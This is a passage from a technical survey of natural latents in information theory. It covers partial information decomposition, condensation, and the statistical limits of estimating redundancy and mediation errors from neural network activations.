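The other repair is to restrict the conjecture to observables whose dependencies form something like a sparse hierarchical graph, on the guess that the physical world mostly has this structure. Sparsity alone isn't enough, because the separately erased string already has a very sparse graph. Each bit is connected only to its own copy, so the graph consists of n disconnected pairs. A workable restriction would probably need to limit how many unrelated things two observables can share, or treat each of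 those things as a separate problem.

### Why the 2026 theorem survives

The refutation does not affect Lorell's theorem of August 2026, which bounds the deterministic errors by a multiple of the stochastic ones. The maximal-redund conjecture would have implied a result of this kind, but such a result does not imply the conjecture. Contributors have strengthened the theorem since its constant, C, reached 96, with a Lean proof that brings C below 7. A computer-assisted proof with a specific distribution shows that C must be above 2.

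Adding independent copies affects the conjecture and the theorem differently. In the conjecture, Ω has to cover every pair at once, while each redund it is compared with can concern a single pair. The theorem compares two latents for the whole system and includes their mediation errors. A latent that ignores most of the pairs mediates poorly, so the stochastic side of the inequality also grows as pairs are added.

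Pochuev's string has a very good natural latent. X2 is an exact mediator, and its only redundancy error is h(ε), or 0.0114 bits at ε = 0.001, although the observables share 999 bits. Where a good natural latent exists, it can still be used in place of a maximal redund, because of the maximality property in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. The counterexamples rule out a guarantee that every pair of observables has an Ω whose errors depend only on how strictly one defines a redund.

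## Synergy and partial information decomposition

A latent can have a redundancy error for two different reasons. If Λ is a copy of X1 in the noisy-copy pair, X1 contains information about Λ that X2 lacks. If Λ records whether two independent coin flips match, neither flip alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it. The error I(Λ; X1 | X2) is positive in both cases and doesn't distinguish between them. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed a way to separate such cases, called partial information decomposition (PID).

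### Four parts and three equations

PID concerns the information that several sources give about a target. Here the sources are the observables X1 and X2, and the target is Λ. Williams and Beer divide I(Λ; X1, X2) into four parts:

- R, the redundant information, which either observable supplies on its own
- U1, the unique information that X1 supplies and X2 doesn't
- U2, the unique information that X2 supplies and X1 doesn't
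- S, the synergy, which only the two together supply

The parts must satisfy three consistency equations:

I(Λ; X1) = R + U1

I(Λ; X2) = R + U2

I(Λ; X1, X2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

The joint distribution fixes the left sides of the three equations, but they can't determine four unknowns. Given any solution, adding the same amount to R and S and subtracting it from U1 and U2 gives another. A PID therefore needs a separate definition of one part, usually R, and researchers have never agreed on which definition to use.

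### Why the errors don't depend on the definition

Subtracting the second equation from the third, and then the first from the third, gives the two redundancy errors:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) = U1 + S

I(Λ; X2 | X1) = U2 + S

The mediation error follows from the co-information, I(X1; X2) − I(X1; X2 | Λ). This quantity stays the same when the three variables swap roles, so it also equals I(Λ; X1) − I(Λ; X1 | X2), which is (R + U1) − (U1 + S). The co-information is therefore R − S, as Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, also derive. Rearranging gives

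I(X1; X2 | Λ) = I(X1; X2) − R + S

Different solutions of the consistency equations give different values for all four parts but the same values for U1 + S, U2 + S and R − S. One can therefore test whether a latent is natural without deciding how to measure redundancy.

If the parts can't be negative, U1 and U2 are each at most the corresponding redundancy error, and S is at most the smaller of the two errors. For Wyner's mediator W in the noisy-copy pair, both redundancy errors are 0.171 bits and the mediation error is zero. S is therefore between 0 and 0.171 bits, and R is between 0.531 and 0.702 bits. The exact value of R within that range depends on the definition of redundancy.

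The three errors add up to

I(X1; X2) − R + U1 + U2 + 3S

This is the stochastic sum in Lorell's theorem. A bit of synergy adds three times as much to the sum as a bit of unique information, because it appears in all three errors.

### Exclusive-or and a shared bit

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Λ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about Λ, so R + U1 and R + U2 are both zero. The two bits together determine Λ, so the four parts add up to 1 bit. If no part is negative, R, U1 and U2 are all zero and S is 1 bit. Each redundancy error is then 0 + 1 = 1 bit, and the mediation error is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

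Now let X1, X2 and Λ all be the same fair bit. X1 and X2 each give 1 bit about Λ, and together they still give only 1 bit, so R is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. The redundancy errors are 0 + 0 = 0, and the mediation error is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

These two cases are easy to tell apart, but simpler measures can't distinguish some other cases. The table adds an unrelated coin and a mixed example from *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014). In the mixed example, each observable contains a shared bit and a private bit, and Λ consists of the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the private bits. All values are in bits.

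| Latent | Information from each observable alone | Co-information | Each redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two independent bits | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bit and exclusive-or of private bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin unrelated to two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mutual information with each observable alone can't distinguish the exclusive-or from the unrelated coin. Co-information can, but it is zero for the coin and also for the mixed latent, whose one bit of redundancy cancels its one bit of synergy. Williams and Beer show that the usual extension of co-information to three observables can't even distinguish the parity of three independent bits, which is pure synergy, from a bit that all three observables copy, which is pure redundancy.

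### Three definitions of redundancy

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to PID in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and find no consensus on which is best. Three of these approaches illustrate the disagreement.

**The minimum measure** is the one Williams and Beer proposed. For each value of Λ, it calculates how much X1 and X2 each reduce the surprise of that value on average, and takes the smaller amount. R is the average of these smaller amounts over the values of Λ.

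**The measure of Bertschinger and colleagues** starts from decisions. X1 has unique information about Λ if there is some bet on Λ for which seeing X1 pays better on average than seeing X2. Whether such a bet exists depends only on how each observable separately relates to Λ. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that keeps the true distribution of (Λ, X1) and of (Λ, X2), and define

U1 = the minimum of I(Λ; X1 | X2) over all such Q

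The true distribution is one of the candidates, so U1 can't exceed the redundancy error, and S is the difference between them.

In the **common-information measure**, from *Intersection Information based on Common Randomness* (2013) by Virgil Griffith and colleagues, R is the information that K gives about Λ. K is the component label that defines Gács–Körner common information.

An example from Williams and Beer's paper separates all three. Two lamps have three possible joint states, each with probability 1/3: both are off, only the first is on, or only the second is on. X1 and X2 are the states of the individual lamps, and Λ records which joint state holds.

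| Measure | R | U1 and U2, each | S | Each redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Common information | 0 | 0.918 | −0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

For the minimum measure, seeing that one lamp is off narrows three cases to two, which gives log2(3/2) = 0.585 bits. At least one lamp is off in every case, and the other lamp gives at least as much information, so the minimum is always 0.585 bits. For the second measure, Λ fixes the states of both lamps, so the true distribution is the only candidate and all of the error counts as unique. For the third, a path of possible combinations connects all the lamp states, so K is constant and R is zero. The errors in the last two columns are the same in every row.

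Each measure has critics. Liardi and colleagues recount an early objection by Malte Harder and colleagues that if Λ records two independent bits, the minimum measure finds 1 bit of redundancy between them. This happens because the measure compares the amount of information each observable carries about Λ without checking whether it is the same information. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives zero in this case, but it works only for two sources, and some critics think it overestimates redundancy by introducing correlations between the sources. The common-information measure, like C_GK, is zero for most noisy data.

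That last measure also shows why the limits on the parts require non-negativity. Let Λ be a copy of X1 in the noisy-copy pair. The measure gives U2 = 0.531 and S = −0.531. These sum to the error I(Λ; X2 | X1), which is zero, but neither is close to zero. Some researchers accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation. Under such a measure, a natural latent's small errors don't imply that it has little unique information or synergy.

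In the discussion of the *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, one participant saw this history as a bad sign for the maximal-redund conjecture, complaining that information theory had only "special cases (Gacs-Korner) and adhockery".

### What no definition can achieve

Part of the disagreement is unavoidable. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no PID can have all three of the following properties, even with two sources:

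1. No part is negative.
2. Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
3. Redundancy obeys a chain rule. If Λ consists of Λ1 and Λ2, the redundancy about Λ is the redundancy about Λ1 plus the redundancy about Λ2 given Λ1.

The counterexample uses two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, and their exclusive-or, M. Let Λ be the pair (X1, M), and suppose we apply the chain rule to X1 first. X2 contains no information about X1, so the redundancy about X1 is 0. Once X1 is known, it can't give any further information about M, so the redundancy about M given X1 is also 0, which makes the total 0.

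If we start with M instead, the first term is also zero, because neither bit alone gives any information about M. But once M is known, X1 and X2 each determine X1, so they have one bit of redundancy about it, and the total is 1 bit. By the second property, the two calculations should agree, because they concern the same latent with its components listed in a different order.

Any two of the three properties are compatible, so a researcher can choose which one to give up. The redundancy error does not require this choice, because conditional mutual information is never negative, does not change under relabelling and obeys the chain rule. For this latent, I(Λ; X1 | X2) is 1 bit in either order. The conflict arises only when one tries to split that bit into U1 and S.

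### Three or more observables

With three observables, a part can combine redundancy and synergy. For example, some information about Λ may be available either from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 together. Its label, {1}{23}, lists the smallest sets of observables that provide it. Three observables have 18 possible labels but only seven consistency equations, one for each non-empty set of observables. Four observables have 166 labels and 15 equations, and eight observables have more than 5 × 10^22 labels.

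Williams and Beer order the labels in a lattice. The label {1}{2} is below {1} because whatever both X1 and X2 supply is included in what X1 supplies. A redundancy measure gives each label a cumulative amount, and subtracting the parts of all lower labels from that amount leaves the label's own part.

The identities for the errors extend to this setting. The strong redundancy error for X1 is the sum of all the parts that X1 can't supply alone. The weak redundancy error for X1 is the sum of the parts that the other observables can't supply without it. For the mediation error, let r be the number of single observables that each supply a given part. Combining the formula for total correlation with an expansion that Matthias and colleagues use in one of their proofs gives

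TC(X | Λ) = TC(X) − the sum over all parts of (r − 1) × the size of the part

With two observables, r − 1 is 1 for R, 0 for the unique parts and −1 for S, which gives the identity derived above.

These formulas need only the consistency equations, but the individual parts are harder to interpret than with two observables. Johannes Rauh and colleagues found the first major obstacle in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014). Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let X3 be their exclusive-or, and let Λ record all three. Each observable supplies 1 bit about Λ, and any two are independent, so it seems reasonable that no two share redundant information about Λ. The observables would then supply three separate bits, but Λ has only two bits of entropy. For the parts to sum to two bits, some part must be −1 bit or less.

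Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the problem lies in the lattice itself. They construct two systems in which Λ consists of three bits, each available from one observable alone or from the other two together. The definitions of the labels therefore assign 1 bit to each of {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} in both systems, and nothing elsewhere. The three bits of Λ are independent in the first system, but in the second the third bit is the exclusive-or of the other two. The observables thus give 3 bits of information about Λ in the first system and 2 in the second, so no formula can recover the total from these values.

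Lyu and colleagues base the sizes of the parts on what the labels mean, without using any particular measure. A measure that satisfies the consistency equations must make the parts of the second system add up to 2 bits, so it must depart from that meaning. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how much information of each kind a system contains. It matters much less for natural latents, because their errors are sums that don't require the individual parts.

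### Concepts that depend on many observables jointly

Mediation and redundancy penalise synergy, so they exclude some useful concepts. Liardi and colleagues give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, where neither letter alone reveals the message. With a perfect cipher and a random key as long as the message, the mediation error and both redundancy errors equal the message's length in bits, although the message is probably what the recipient cares about most.

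Parity is the standard example of synergy with many observables. If X1, ..., Xn are independent fair bits, any n − 1 of them give no information about whether the sum of all n is odd, so even the weak redundancy error is 1 bit. Parity is also a worse mediator than a constant, because the bits are independent until the parity is known, and then any n − 1 of them determine the last.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether this is a defect. One saw no reason to treat parity differently from energy, since a system's dynamics can conserve either. Another replied that knowing most of the particles in a gas is enough to estimate its energy, while knowing most of the bits in a string does not help find its parity.

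Both are partly right, because the answer depends on the choice of observables. Suppose a string of bits changes completely at random between two times, except that its parity stays the same. If the observables are the individual bits at one time, parity fails as before. If they are the two whole strings, one from each time, parity is an exact natural latent, since each string determines it and the strings are independent given the parity. A concept that depends on many variables jointly can therefore be natural if it recurs in several groups of them, but not if it appears only once.

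### Redundancy over chosen sets

A LessWrong commenter proposed using the lattice to describe such cases. A latent is a redund over a collection of sets if each set nearly determines it. For strong redundancy, the sets are the single observables, and for weak redundancy, each set leaves out one observable. The commenter suggested preferring latents for which the sufficient sets are many and small, and combining this preference with the mediation condition.

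In the earlier example with four observables, X1 and X2 copy one bit and X3 and X4 copy another. The latent that records both bits satisfies weak redundancy, but that condition doesn't show that two observables can be enough to determine it. The latent is also a redund over {13}{14}{23}{24}, which means that any one of these pairs is enough.

This description also shows when the main theorem applies, because the theorem requires two disjoint groups of observables that each determine the redund. Here {13} and {24} are disjoint, so any mediator between (X1, X3) and (X2, X4) determines both bits. The parity of n independent bits has only one sufficient set, the whole string, so the theorem gives no guarantee about it.

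The proposal avoids the dispute over redundancy measures because each condition is an ordinary conditional entropy. The commenter was thinking of groups of agents with partly overlapping observations, who could look for the latents that every member of a subgroup can determine. The commenter also suggested adding each latent to the list of observables, so that higher-level latents could be functions of lower-level ones. The drawback is that there are many candidates, since each label in the lattice is a different version of the redundancy condition. The commenter also gave no theorem about which collection to prefer when one has more sets and another has smaller ones.

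### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, considers many sets of observables at once. It uses several latents, each with a scope, the set of observables that the latent is about. The latents whose scopes include an observable must be enough to reconstruct it. To answer a question about some of the observables, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps with them. The score for that question is the number of bits read, where each latent counts only for what isn't already revealed by the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of those observables, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every question.

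*Elementary Condensation* illustrates this with an example of three words. A fair coin flip determines their topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two equally likely options for that topic. The table compares three ways to store the data.

| Storage | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 4 | 6 |
| The topic with scope {1,2,3}, plus one bit for each word | 3 | 4 |
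| The topic with scope {2,3}, plus word 1 in full | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 3 | 4 |

The second system is perfect. The third contains the same topic bit but gives it the wrong scope, so answering a question about words 1 and 2 involves reading the topic twice.

The connection with natural latents is easy to see for two observables. Let Λ have scope {1,2}, and store X1 and X2 under their own scopes. A question about X1 alone costs H(Λ) + H(X1 | Λ), which exceeds H(X1) by H(Λ | X1), the deterministic redundancy error. A question about both exceeds the minimum by

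I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ | X1, X2)

This is the mediation error plus the private noise. A natural latent with errors of at most ε thus gives a condensation within 2ε of the minimum for every question. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* proves the same for any number of observables.

It also proves results in the other direction. Given a good condensation and any group of observables, the latents whose scope includes more than one member of the group jointly form an approximate natural latent over the group, with weak redundancy. The redundancy is strong if the group has almost no shared structure on a smaller scale. For example, if points fall into four clusters that form two pairs, a single condensation can contain the centre of each cluster and each pair, while a single strong natural latent over all the points could contain only information available from every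 point.

By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, if two condensations of the same observables are perfect, the latents at or above any scope in one (those whose scope contains it) determine the latents at or above that scope in the other. For a single latent shared by all the observables, this reduces to the uniqueness of natural latents. The guarantee is weaker when the scores are imperfect, because information can end up in neighbouring scopes, and recovering a concept from one condensation may require a larger group of latents in the other.

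Synergy can also rule out a perfect condensation, in which every observable in a latent's scope must determine the latent. Suppose the three observables are two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. Any two are independent, so no latent with more than one of them in its scope can contain any information. Each observable must then be stored separately, and answering a question about all three requires 3 bits instead of the minimum of 2. The same one-bit discrepancy prevented Rauh and colleagues from obtaining a non-negative decomposition.

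Critics also object that condensation ignores the computation needed to reconstruct the observables from the latents, and that it relies on people asking about several observables at once, since otherwise storing each one separately would be just as good. *Elementary Condensation* points out that the theory explains how to score a system of latents but not how to find one, and that the number of possible scopes doubles with every additional observable. The paper scores features from small language models but doesn't test the theory's central prediction, that two systems with good scores contain the same concepts.

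## Estimating the conditions from neural network activations

The theorems assume that the joint distribution of the observables is known. A researcher studying a trained network has only samples from that distribution, usually long vectors of continuous values. Samples can be enough to guarantee that a latent is nearly redundant, but they rarely give a comparable guarantee for mediation. Several published studies have measured related quantities, but none appears to have estimated all three errors for a trained network's activations.

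### What to measure

Suppose a language model reads the two halves of a document separately. X1 and X2 can be its activations at the end of each half, and the latent can be the document's language, which can be identified from either half. The model reads the halves separately because, if it read the whole document at once, its attention mechanism could copy details of the first half into the activations for the second, and the observables would then share those details as well as the language.

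Some pairs of observables make the test too easy. If X1 and X2 are successive layers and the later one is a function of the earlier one, the later layer is an exact natural latent. The test is also too easy when X1 and X2 are the activations of two networks given the same image. Different images almost always produce different activations in each network, so on a fixed set of images the image's identity is an exact natural latent, whatever the networks have learned. The image's class can have a much larger error. With 10,000 images in ten equal classes, 1000 images remain possible once the class is known, so the mediation error of the class is log2 1000, or about 10 bits.

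The latent can be a label that people supply, the output of a probe (a small classifier applied to activations), or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. If a probe output or feature is computed from X1, then H(Λ | X1) = 0, and only H(Λ | X2) has to be measured. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three simple baselines match fully trained autoencoders, so autoencoder features need a control. A redundant feature is not very interesting if the baselines produce equally redundant ones.

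Which errors must be small depends on the claim. A natural latent requires all three to be small. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that any mediator determines any redund requires only that the concept's two redundancy errors and the mediation error of whatever latent the other model uses be small.

### Infinite information

Most work on measuring information in neural networks has estimated I(X; T), the mutual information between the input X and a layer T. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby divided each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1, then counted how often each combination occurred over 4096 equally likely inputs. They reported that networks first fit the labels and then slowly compress their inputs. Andrew Saxe and colleagues soon found that the compression depended on the activation function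 and the estimator, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained that the binned estimates measure how activations cluster. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, different inputs almost always produce different activations. With 4096 equally likely inputs, I(X; T) is therefore 12 bits throughout training, and with continuous inputs it is infinite. The binned estimate still falls when the activations of similar inputs move into the same bins.

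This problem affects mediation much more than redundancy. A label with ten values can't share more than 3.32 bits with anything, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) accordingly treats the information between a layer and a finite label as reasonable to estimate. The mediation error has no such bound. If X1 and X2 both contain a copy of the same continuous neuron, and Λ doesn't determine its value, I(X1; X2 | Λ) is infinite.

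Adding noise to the copies of a shared neuron makes the mediation error finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. For example, let the shared neuron have a standard deviation of 1 and each copy receive its own Gaussian noise. With a constant latent, the mediation error is 2.8 bits if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.1 bits if it is 0.01.

Goldfeld and colleagues chose the noise by making it part of the network. Their classifier of handwritten digits made 50 validation errors without internal noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2200 with 0.5. Since noise of 0.1 added almost no errors, it is fair to ignore detail finer than that. However, the estimator needs many samples, and the number grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Under their theorem, an error of about 0.8 required four billion samples, although four million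 gave stable results in practice.

Other researchers changed the network in different ways. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that I(X; T) is finite if the network multiplies its activations by Gaussian noise, a form of dropout. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses networks with low-precision activations, for which one can compute the information exactly on a finite dataset. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. They often saw compression late in training, but it did not consistently coincide with better performance on new data.

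### Too few samples per bin

Discrete activations leave a statistical problem. The plug-in estimate replaces each probability with the frequency in the sample. For independent variables with r and s values, chance coincidences look like dependence, and *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the resulting bias for n samples as approximately

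(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats

A nat is 1.44 bits. For the mediation error, this bias appears once for each value of the latent. With 16 bins per observable, 8 latent values and 10,000 samples, the total is

8 × 15 × 15 / 20,000 = 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits

That would make a test for an error of 0.05 bits unreliable. A simple way to check for bias is to shuffle X1 among the samples that have the same latent value and estimate again. Shuffling destroys any real dependence, so the new estimate is entirely bias.

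Sixteen bins are very few for a vector of activations. But if the bins are so fine that every sample has its own, the estimated mediation error is log2 1250, or 10.3 bits, for 1250 samples per latent value, even if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The estimated redundancy error, by contrast, is too low. When each bin of X2 contains a single sample, that bin seems to determine Λ, so the plug-in estimates of H(Λ | X2) and I(Λ; X1 | X2) are both zero, and even a random label would appear to be a perfect redund.

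Nothnagel and Geiger worked out how wide a binary layer can be before its estimated entropy falls below the true value. About 800 samples suffice for seven neurons, and 10,000 for ten. When they tested 1000 samples of independent random bits, the estimate began to fall short at around eight bits and eventually levelled off at log2 1000.

Standard corrections don't extend the range much. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four. Where the samples filled the table of counts well, the best-known correction, Miller–Madow, subtracted 0.114 bits on average, less than the variation between training runs. Where the samples filled it poorly, Miller–Madow subtracted 3.7 bits and produced negative information estimates, as low as −3.2 bits. The other three corrections also failed, and their errors are arguably worse because they are harder to notice.

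### Limits on every method

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that some guarantees are impossible for any estimator. Suppose a method turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then on any distribution, with probability at least 96%, the bound it gives is at most

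2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 samples this is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. The reason is that N draws from a huge set look the same as N draws from a set of only a few times N² possibilities, because repeats are rare in both. The smaller set has an entropy of only about 2 ln N.

This limit matters less for natural latents than it might seem, because a lower bound on the mediation error is useful for rejecting a latent, and 34 bits is more than enough for that. Showing that an error is small is harder.

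No general test can determine whether the error I(Λ; X1 | X2) is zero when X2 is a vector of activations. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that there is no general test of conditional independence when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time on every conditionally independent distribution, it also detects each real dependence at most 5% of the time.

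Shah and Peters note that if the latent is discrete, one can test mediation by testing independence separately for each of the latent's values, for example by the shuffling described above. But an approximate natural latent usually has a small positive error, so the test will reject it given a large enough sample, however good it is. With a small sample, the test may accept a bad latent.

For continuous conditioning variables, every usable test of conditional independence requires an extra assumption. Shah and Peters predict each of the two variables from the conditioning variable and check whether the prediction errors are correlated. This works if the predictions are accurate and any remaining dependence shows up as correlation. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) instead relies on a generative model that has learned one variable's distribution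 given the conditioning variable.

### A certificate for redundancy

Deterministic redundancy avoids most of these difficulties, because a classifier's loss on new data is an upper bound on conditional entropy. If q(Λ | X1) is the classifier's prediction, its expected loss is

E[ −log2 q(Λ | X1) ] = H(Λ | X1) + E[ D_KL( P[Λ | X1] || q(Λ | X1) ) ]

The last term is never negative. A poor classifier therefore gives a loose bound but not a false one, and nobody needs to know the distribution of the activations. In practice:

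1. Choose a latent with a few discrete values, such as whether a feature is on or off.
2. Train a classifier to predict it from X1.
3. Keep the classifier's probabilities away from zero, so that no single loss exceeds some maximum F.
4. Average the loss over N new samples.
5. Add a margin of F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ), where δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong.
6. Repeat with X2.

The margin comes from a cross-entropy theorem by McAllester and Stratos. If the latent has two values and the classifier's probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, F is 6.64 bits. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is then 0.09 bits, so if the average loss is 0.05 bits, H(Λ | X1) is at most 0.14 bits with 95% confidence. A million samples would reduce the margin to 0.009 bits.

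The samples must be independent, so a thousand words from one document don't count as a thousand samples. Rare features need care because their H(Λ | X1) is always small. A feature that is on 1% of the time has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so H(Λ | X1) can't exceed that even if the activations are useless for predicting it.

The certificate also gives an upper bound on the stochastic redundancy error, I(Λ; X1 | X2), because private noise can only increase the deterministic error. The bound holds even though there is no general test for whether I(Λ; X1 | X2) is zero.

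### Why mediation is harder

The mediation error is a difference of two entropies:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = H(X1 | Λ) − H(X1 | X2, Λ)

Predictive models give an upper bound on each entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the entropies. If the true entropies are 5.0 and 4.9 bits and the models' losses are 5.1 and 5.3 bits, the estimated error is −0.2 bits, while the true error is 0.1 bits.

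McAllester and Stratos still recommend this kind of estimate for ordinary mutual information, because it is often the most accurate. They compared it with two neural estimators that maximise lower bounds, MINE and CPC, on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, with 128 samples per training step. The values are in nats.

| True information | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
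| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

CPC can't exceed ln 128 = 4.85 here. The difference of entropies had the advantage of using a Gaussian model on Gaussian data, although a slightly wrong model did about as well. On real text, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for the same articles shuffled. An error of 2.4 bits is small compared with 120, but it would hide a mediation error as small as a natural latent is supposed to have.

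If the activations are discrete, dropping the second entropy gives an upper bound on the mediation error, H(X1 | Λ). This bound is useful only if the latent nearly determines the activations, as it probably did in a digit classifier studied by Nothnagel and Geiger. At the end of training, the entropy of the classifier's layer was only slightly above log2 10, which suggests that the layer had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

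If both observables have few values, *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals that one can apply at each value of the latent. But binning activations can hide dependence between them. Two neurons might agree only in their third decimal place and look independent in wide bins, so an upper bound on the binned error isn't an upper bound on the error of the raw activations.

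An experimenter can make mediation hold by design. If each pair consists of two images drawn independently from one class, and the network processes the images separately, the class is an exact mediator for the network's activations. The experimenter can then use a classifier's loss to certify the redundancy conditions. This shows that the network preserves a shared concept built into the pairs, but not which latents mediate between parts of natural data.

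### Estimators of conditional mutual information

When no bound is available, one can estimate I(X1; X2 | Λ) directly. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2025), in *TENDE*, built such an estimator from a diffusion model, a network that learns a distribution by learning to remove noise. Applied to mediation, it works like this:

1. Collect samples of X1, X2 and Λ.
2. Add a random amount of Gaussian noise to X1.
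3. Train a network to estimate the score of the noisy X1, the gradient of its log-probability. The network must do this both when it sees X2 and Λ and when it sees only Λ.
4. Take the squared difference between the two scores and average it over samples and noise levels, with a weight for each level.

If X2 gives no information about X1 once Λ is known, the true scores are equal and the result is zero. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prefer this version to others that subtract one estimate from another, because it can't be negative. But this also means that errors in the learned scores push the estimate upward when the true value is near zero, so shuffled data are again a useful baseline.

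Tests of the method mostly used simulated time series with known answers, typically with 10,000 samples and five runs per setting. The estimates stayed close to the truth when irrelevant dimensions were added and grew correctly when independent copies were stacked, while several competing methods failed at one or both. The method was also applied to a sleeping patient's breathing and heart rate. None of these tests used network activations.

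Diffusion estimators have trouble with very strong dependence because even a little added noise erases much of it. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) calls this loss potentially catastrophic. If two Gaussian variables of variance 1 share 14.4 bits, adding noise with a variance of 0.001 to one of them leaves only 5.0 bits. A good mediator leaves little dependence, so the problem should mainly affect bad mediators, whose estimated errors would be too small.

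*FMMI* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a learned flow that carries one distribution into another. It estimates ordinary mutual information, so to condition on a discrete latent, one would run it at each value of the latent and average the results. The older nearest-neighbour approach is simpler but biased upward. *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) subtracts the value expected under conditional independence, but its method for choosing the neighbourhood size reintroduces some upward bias when the true value is low, which is the case of interest here.

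*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found neural estimators reliable only if the dependence lies in a few dimensions and the sample is large enough to resolve it. It also recommends a rule for stopping training before the estimate grows uncontrollably. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) describes compressing the variables before estimation as routine. A classifier that sees only part of X1 still gives a valid upper bound on the redundancy error H(Λ | X1), but compressing X1 or X2 can lower the mediation error and never raise it, so a bad mediator may appear to satisfy the mediation condition.

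### Learning the shared latent

The methods above evaluate a latent that someone has already chosen. The relaxation of Gács–Körner common information by Kleinman and colleagues learns one from pairs of samples:

1. Two encoders, one for each observable, each output a distribution over a common latent and a distribution over a unique latent.
2. A decoder reconstructs both observables from the latents.
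3. One penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions over the common latent.
4. Another penalty charges for information in the latents, at a higher rate for the unique ones, so that shared information goes into the common latent.
5. During training, the common latent comes from either encoder at random.

In the main experiment, the two observables were pictures of simple 3D scenes that shared the scale, shape and orientation of an object but had independently chosen colours. The shared factors are an exact natural latent by construction. The table shows how many bits of information Kleinman and colleagues recovered about each factor.

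| Factor | Entropy | In the common latent | In the unique latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 3.32 | −0.01 | 3.31 |
| Wall colour | 3.32 | −0.02 | 3.31 |
| Object colour | 3.32 | −0.03 | 3.31 |
| Scale | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Orientation | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

The separation is nearly complete. The values are estimates of lower bounds, so they can fall slightly below zero. This is the closest result to a successful search for a natural latent with neural networks. But the observables were images, not activations, and Kleinman and colleagues knew in advance which factors were shared. On other data, the method does not measure mediation. Its built-in measure of the common information, the rate, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Here the rate was 15.0, although the shared factors contain only 8.91 bits.

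The divergence between the encoders is more useful because, measured on new pairs, it bounds the stochastic redundancy errors up to sampling error, even for a continuous latent. If Λ is drawn from the first encoder alone, X2 adds no information about Λ once X1 is known, so the error I(Λ; X2 | X1) is zero. The other error, I(Λ; X1 | X2), is at most the average KL divergence from the first encoder's distribution to the second's, for the same reason that a classifier's cross-entropy loss is at least the conditional entropy of the labels.

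### Three variables that mediate for one another

The three-variable search proposed in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* needs no training at all. The variables themselves serve as the latents. For each triple A, B and C, one estimates

I(A; B | C), I(A; C | B) and I(B; C | A)

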